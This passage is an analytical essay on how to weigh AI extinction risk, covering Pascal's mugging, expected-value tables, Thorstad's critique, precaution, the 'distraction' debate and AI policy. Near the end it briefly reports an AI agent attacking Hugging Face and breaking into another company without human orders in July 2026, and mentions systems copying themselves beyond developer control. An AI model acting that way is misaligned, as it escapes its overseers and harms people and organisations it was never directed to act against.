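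Price's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. By the same reasoning, setting aside the risk of extinction requires a much stronger case than continuing to examine it.

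Price's threshold helps us decide when to stop ignoring a threat, but not when to put it first. A health ministry takes hundreds of diseases seriously and still has to decide which ones to spend money on. Even alien invasion might meet the threshold if we applied it per century. Half a billion years without an invasion gives an upper bound of 6 in 10 million per century, which is six times the aviation figure, though the true risk could be far lower.

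### A mugger without a gun

A stricter version of Price's rule shows how it could go wrong. Suppose we ignore any danger whose expected deaths (the number it would kill, multiplied by its probability) fall below some limit *L*. We could then ignore a danger that would kill *N* people only if its probability were below *L* ÷ *N*. If NASA's managers had been willing to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people, *L* would be 0.00007. For eight billion people the bar would be

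0.00007 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about one in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology was as safe as that, so anyone able to imagine a way for it to kill everybody could block it. Price doesn't propose this formula, but he does consider the problem behind it, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore

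10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

in exchange for one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. He could find the mugger's promises less probable as they grow, as he does earlier in the dialogue when he points out that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. He could also ask why giving up the wallet is more likely to bring a vast reward than keeping it, since for all he knows another magician rewards people who refuse. Or he could deny that a quadrillion happy days are a quadrillion times as good as one.

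Price replies that the objection is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". He is right about the size, since the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is 38 trillion times Pascal's probability. The superforecasters also have a record of good forecasts, which the mugger lacks.

The objection has more force against an individual donor or researcher, who might be almost certain to make no difference. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minuscule chance that an everyday action could change it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers that working on such causes is no different in principle from voting, which most people don't regard as a mugging although one vote hardly ever decides an election. That is a fair answer if the chance of making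 a difference is comparable to a voter's, but it doesn't help somebody who admits that the chance is one in a quadrillion and multiplies it by an enormous number of future lives.

### What the multiplication shows

To rank two threats, we need to know what an effort against each would achieve. Counting only people alive now, the basic sum is

lives saved in expectation = population × probability × share of the risk removed.

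The table uses a population of eight billion. For AI, it uses the specialists' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction by 2100. For aliens, it uses the upper bound on the chance of an invasion, 6 in 10 million a century, on the assumption that any invasion would kill everyone.

| | Probability | Expected deaths | Lives saved by removing 1% of the risk | Lives saved by removing a millionth |
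|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high estimate | 3% | 240 million | 2.4 million | 240 |
| AI, low estimate | 0.38% | 30.4 million | 304,000 | 30 |
| Aliens, upper bound | 0.00006% | 4,800 | 48 | 0.005 |

If both efforts worked equally well, AI would deserve far more attention on either estimate, since even the low one gives over 6,000 times as many lives as the bound for aliens. But suppose the AI effort removed only a millionth of the risk while the alien effort removed 1 per cent. The AI effort would still save more lives on the high estimate, 240 against 48, but the alien effort would save more on the low estimate, 48 against 30. So a person can accept everything experts say about the danger of AI and still reject a programme because they think it won't work. An effort can even increase the risk, for example if safety research also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

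It is hard to see what would remove 1 per cent of the risk from aliens. The main precaution is to avoid sending messages, but the bound of 6 in 10 million applies only if aliens would attack whether or not we transmitted, in which case silence achieves nothing. Silence may help if an attack would depend on our transmitting, but then the bound no longer applies.

The bound is also a poor basis for comparison because it depends on how much evidence we count. If we count only the 200,000 years of our own species, it rises to 0.15 per cent a century, and removing 1 per cent of the risk saves 120,000 lives instead of 48, even though the actual danger from aliens is unchanged. An upper bound rises as the evidence gets thinner, so treating upper bounds as estimates gives most priority to the threats we know least about.

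Priority also depends on cost. If the AI effort cost a billion dollars and removed 1 per cent of the low estimate, it would save a life in expectation for about $3,300. An alien effort that saved 48 lives could match this only if it cost less than about $160,000. That might pay for an international meeting about who may send messages into space, but not for a defence programme. These costs are invented, and the assumed reductions in risk have hardly more basis. Critics of AI forecasts concentrate on the probability, which forecasters have at least tried to estimate, but few people estimate how well a proposed policy would work.

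### Counting people who do not exist yet

Some people who want to give extinction priority also count future generations. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future. If so, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would save 10²² lives in expectation. This brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs benefits that are far more certain.

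The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such calculations are badly wrong even if we care about future people as much as present ones. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he says that people who make them confuse cumulative risk with the risk in one period, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations grow.

Even a small reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction over the whole future, can require large reductions in risk across many centuries. Suppose humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of the next thousand centuries. The chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To raise that to one in 100, people would have to more than halve the risk in every century, and people alive today have little influence over most of them.

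Background risk is all the danger that remains after someone has dealt with the one they are working on. A simple model shows why it matters. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, and *v* the value of each century that humanity survives. If we survive this one, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* ÷ *r*. Removing a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

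*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

In this model, eliminating this century's risk is worth one extra century of human life, whether the risk was one in five or one in a thousand. That is a lot, but far less than 10⁵² lives.

A defender can reply that the danger won't stay constant. If humanity survives the invention of advanced AI, later centuries might be much safer. Suppose the risk is 3 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. The gain is then *f* × 0.03 × (*v* ÷ 0.0001), or 300 times what it was under constant risk. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether we live at an unusually dangerous time, and we have no more evidence about that than about AI itself.

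*Summary*, an account of Thorstad's argument, gives an example about population growth based on a model by another philosopher, Tarsney, in which humanity spreads from planet to planet. If settling each planet takes 1,000 years, the model favours work on existential risk only while the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145 per cent a century. If settlers move on at once, the limit is nearly ten times higher.

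In *There's a typo in the title of this post*, Thorstad says that such mistakes have inflated the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. He may well be right about calculations that depend on the distant future. The table above leaves out future generations, so his objections hardly affect it. Anyone who thinks its probabilities are about right has a reason to act for the sake of people who already exist.

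### When caution is also a risk

Price's rule resembles the precautionary principle, which in its strong form puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk. Cass Sunstein, who wrote about probability neglect, objected to this in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He thinks the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Releasing a powerful AI system might lead to a disaster, but blocking it might delay a medicine that would save many lives, or leave the technology to a less careful country. The principle gives a clear answer only if people consider one of these dangers and ignore the rest. Sunstein argues that they often do, because they feel losses more than missed gains and worry most about whichever danger comes easily to mind.

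The maximin rule is for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. It chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology to which regulators should apply the rule.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates the rule with a choice devised by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the outcomes are, B is better, since nobody would risk being shot for an extra $50. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends the rule when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face a possible outcome they could hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

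Aliens and AI meet different conditions for priority. Sending messages to the stars brings few obvious benefits that couldn't wait a century, so people would give up little by staying quiet, but an alien attack may be too far-fetched to count as a realistic threat. The threat from AI is realistic enough to worry many specialists, but the gains from AI could be enormous, and Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst case would mean losing extraordinary benefits in health and safety.

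Delay can therefore lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a pause delayed it by five years. Five million people would die whom AI could have saved. To make up for that, the pause would have to remove about 2 per cent of the risk of extinction on the table's high estimate, or about 16 per cent on its low estimate. The figure of a million is invented, and people who doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to kill everyone should probably also doubt that it will cure many diseases. But the example shows why two people who care only about saving lives can disagree about a pause.

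Sunstein thinks regulators who lack probabilities can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He also allows that some measures are worth taking across the whole range of possibilities. For example, if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range they fall.

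### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harms

In June 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories of existential risk fearmongering, compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, and said they helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* made the same argument that August. Its examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

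Price points out that Nature lacked the expert support to justify such a confident dismissal, and he calls the editorial's tone "little short of reckless". He also makes the simpler objection that people can worry about both kinds of harm, especially since the same laws and regulators will often deal with both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The editorial may still be right that companies benefit from talk of all-powerful machines, but that doesn't affect whether the machines would be dangerous.

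Talk of extinction could in principle take limited time and money from work on AI's present harms. It could also take them from something unrelated to AI, or draw more people to the whole subject of AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that it distracted individual readers, but Nature's complaint was mainly about public debate and regulation.

Public attention doesn't seem to have moved away from AI's present harms. GPT-4's launch, an open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction all came in spring 2023. Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were higher afterwards than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and these events, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Prominent critics who work on present harms also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

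To separate the effect of talk about extinction from general excitement about AI, we can assume that the excitement was the only thing driving both kinds of search. The figures would then imply that interest in extinction slightly reduced interest in copyright, slightly increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and had no clear effect on most other topics. But the excitement can't have been the only influence. For example, writers and artists were suing AI companies in the same months, which would affect searches about copyright whatever anybody said about extinction.

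Some foundations increased their grants. The table lists three cases in which a foundation supported the same organisation in 2021 and again in 2023, with the average amount per year for each grant.

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 a year | $443,000 a year |
| Ford, to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 a year | $550,000 a year |
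| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $100,000 a year | $175,000 a year |

In November 2023 ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 figures may partly reflect what they thought before extinction was in the news. Three pairs of grants are a very small sample, and they don't show how much more the organisations might have received otherwise.

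### What governments did

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month looks more like a distraction from present harms. Of its four discussions about risks, three concerned extreme dangers and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said present harms were important but that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them.

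American laws since then have covered both. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That September California adopted a law on frontier AI (the most advanced systems). It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks. Two weeks later the state adopted another law, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to take precautions against suicide and self-harm among users. Both California laws took effect in January 2026.

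Governments have also neglected present and catastrophic harms at the same time. According to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), the Trump administration withdrew Biden's AI policy soon after taking office and proposed cutting the National Institute of Standards and Technology's budget by more than 40 per cent. In March 2026 the administration published a framework that would override state AI laws and speed up the use of AI across the economy. Biden's order had covered both biased software and catastrophe, so people worried about either lost something when it was withdrawn. If talk of extinction were drawing protection away from present harms, we might expect one side to gain when the other lost.

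The trends rule out the strongest claim, that talk of extinction has stopped governments and funders from acting on present harms, but they don't rule out some distraction. ChatGPT made every AI topic more prominent, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. A count of laws passed also doesn't show whether they are enforced, or which bills legislators dropped for lack of time. To measure distraction, researchers would need to find places where news about extinction surged for some unrelated reason and compare what happened to bills on discrimination there and elsewhere.

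Narayanan, the critic of extinction estimates, has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics campaigns have often helped each other, even though the people in them are mostly unwilling to work together.

### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on measures that would be useful either way. Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* reports that a group of AI experts wanted governments to register advanced models, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, monitor the use of supercomputers and test systems for dangerous abilities before release. They also wanted governments to be ready to require licences for future systems that might escape control, or to pause their development.

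| Response | If catastrophe is very unlikely | If catastrophe is a serious possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Regulators still learn about fraud, leaks and faulty products. | Warnings may come early, but a report cannot stop a system. |
| Research on safety | Ordinary systems become more reliable. | Researchers may find a solution, or may help companies build faster. |
| Preparing to pause | Governments spend some money on staff and legal work. | They can act within days instead of months. |
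| Pausing now | People wait longer for the benefits and gain little. | Researchers gain time, provided that all the main developers stop. |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to defend. A duty to report to an office outside the company might have prompted an earlier investigation of the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also help a regulator who cares only about present harms, since the same office could receive reports of chatbots that encourage suicide or software that rejects black tenants.

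Cheap measures also have drawbacks. Monitoring supercomputers gives governments sensitive information about companies, and reports that nobody reads can make people feel safer than they are. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent may also reasonably consider these measures far too weak, because they help detect a danger but don't stop it.

Some precautions against hostile aliens also require little sacrifice. Searching for signals is worthwhile as astronomy even if nobody is out there, and consulting other countries before sending a message takes little more than time. A permanent ban on messages would mean giving up more, including any benefits of contact, but still far less than halting AI would.

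A pause is the hardest to judge because so much depends on details that polls leave out. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, the risk may hardly change. A pause without an agreed end may also last longer than anyone intended, because people tend to prefer the existing arrangement. But a government that hasn't worked out how to stop development can't do it quickly in an emergency.

Preparing for a pause without starting one avoids some of these drawbacks, but only if governments decide beforehand what would trigger the pause. The trigger could be an ability in an AI system, such as copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or it could be an event. If the event were an AI agent breaking into another company without human orders, the attack in July 2026 would have met the condition, and governments would have had to decide whether to follow through.
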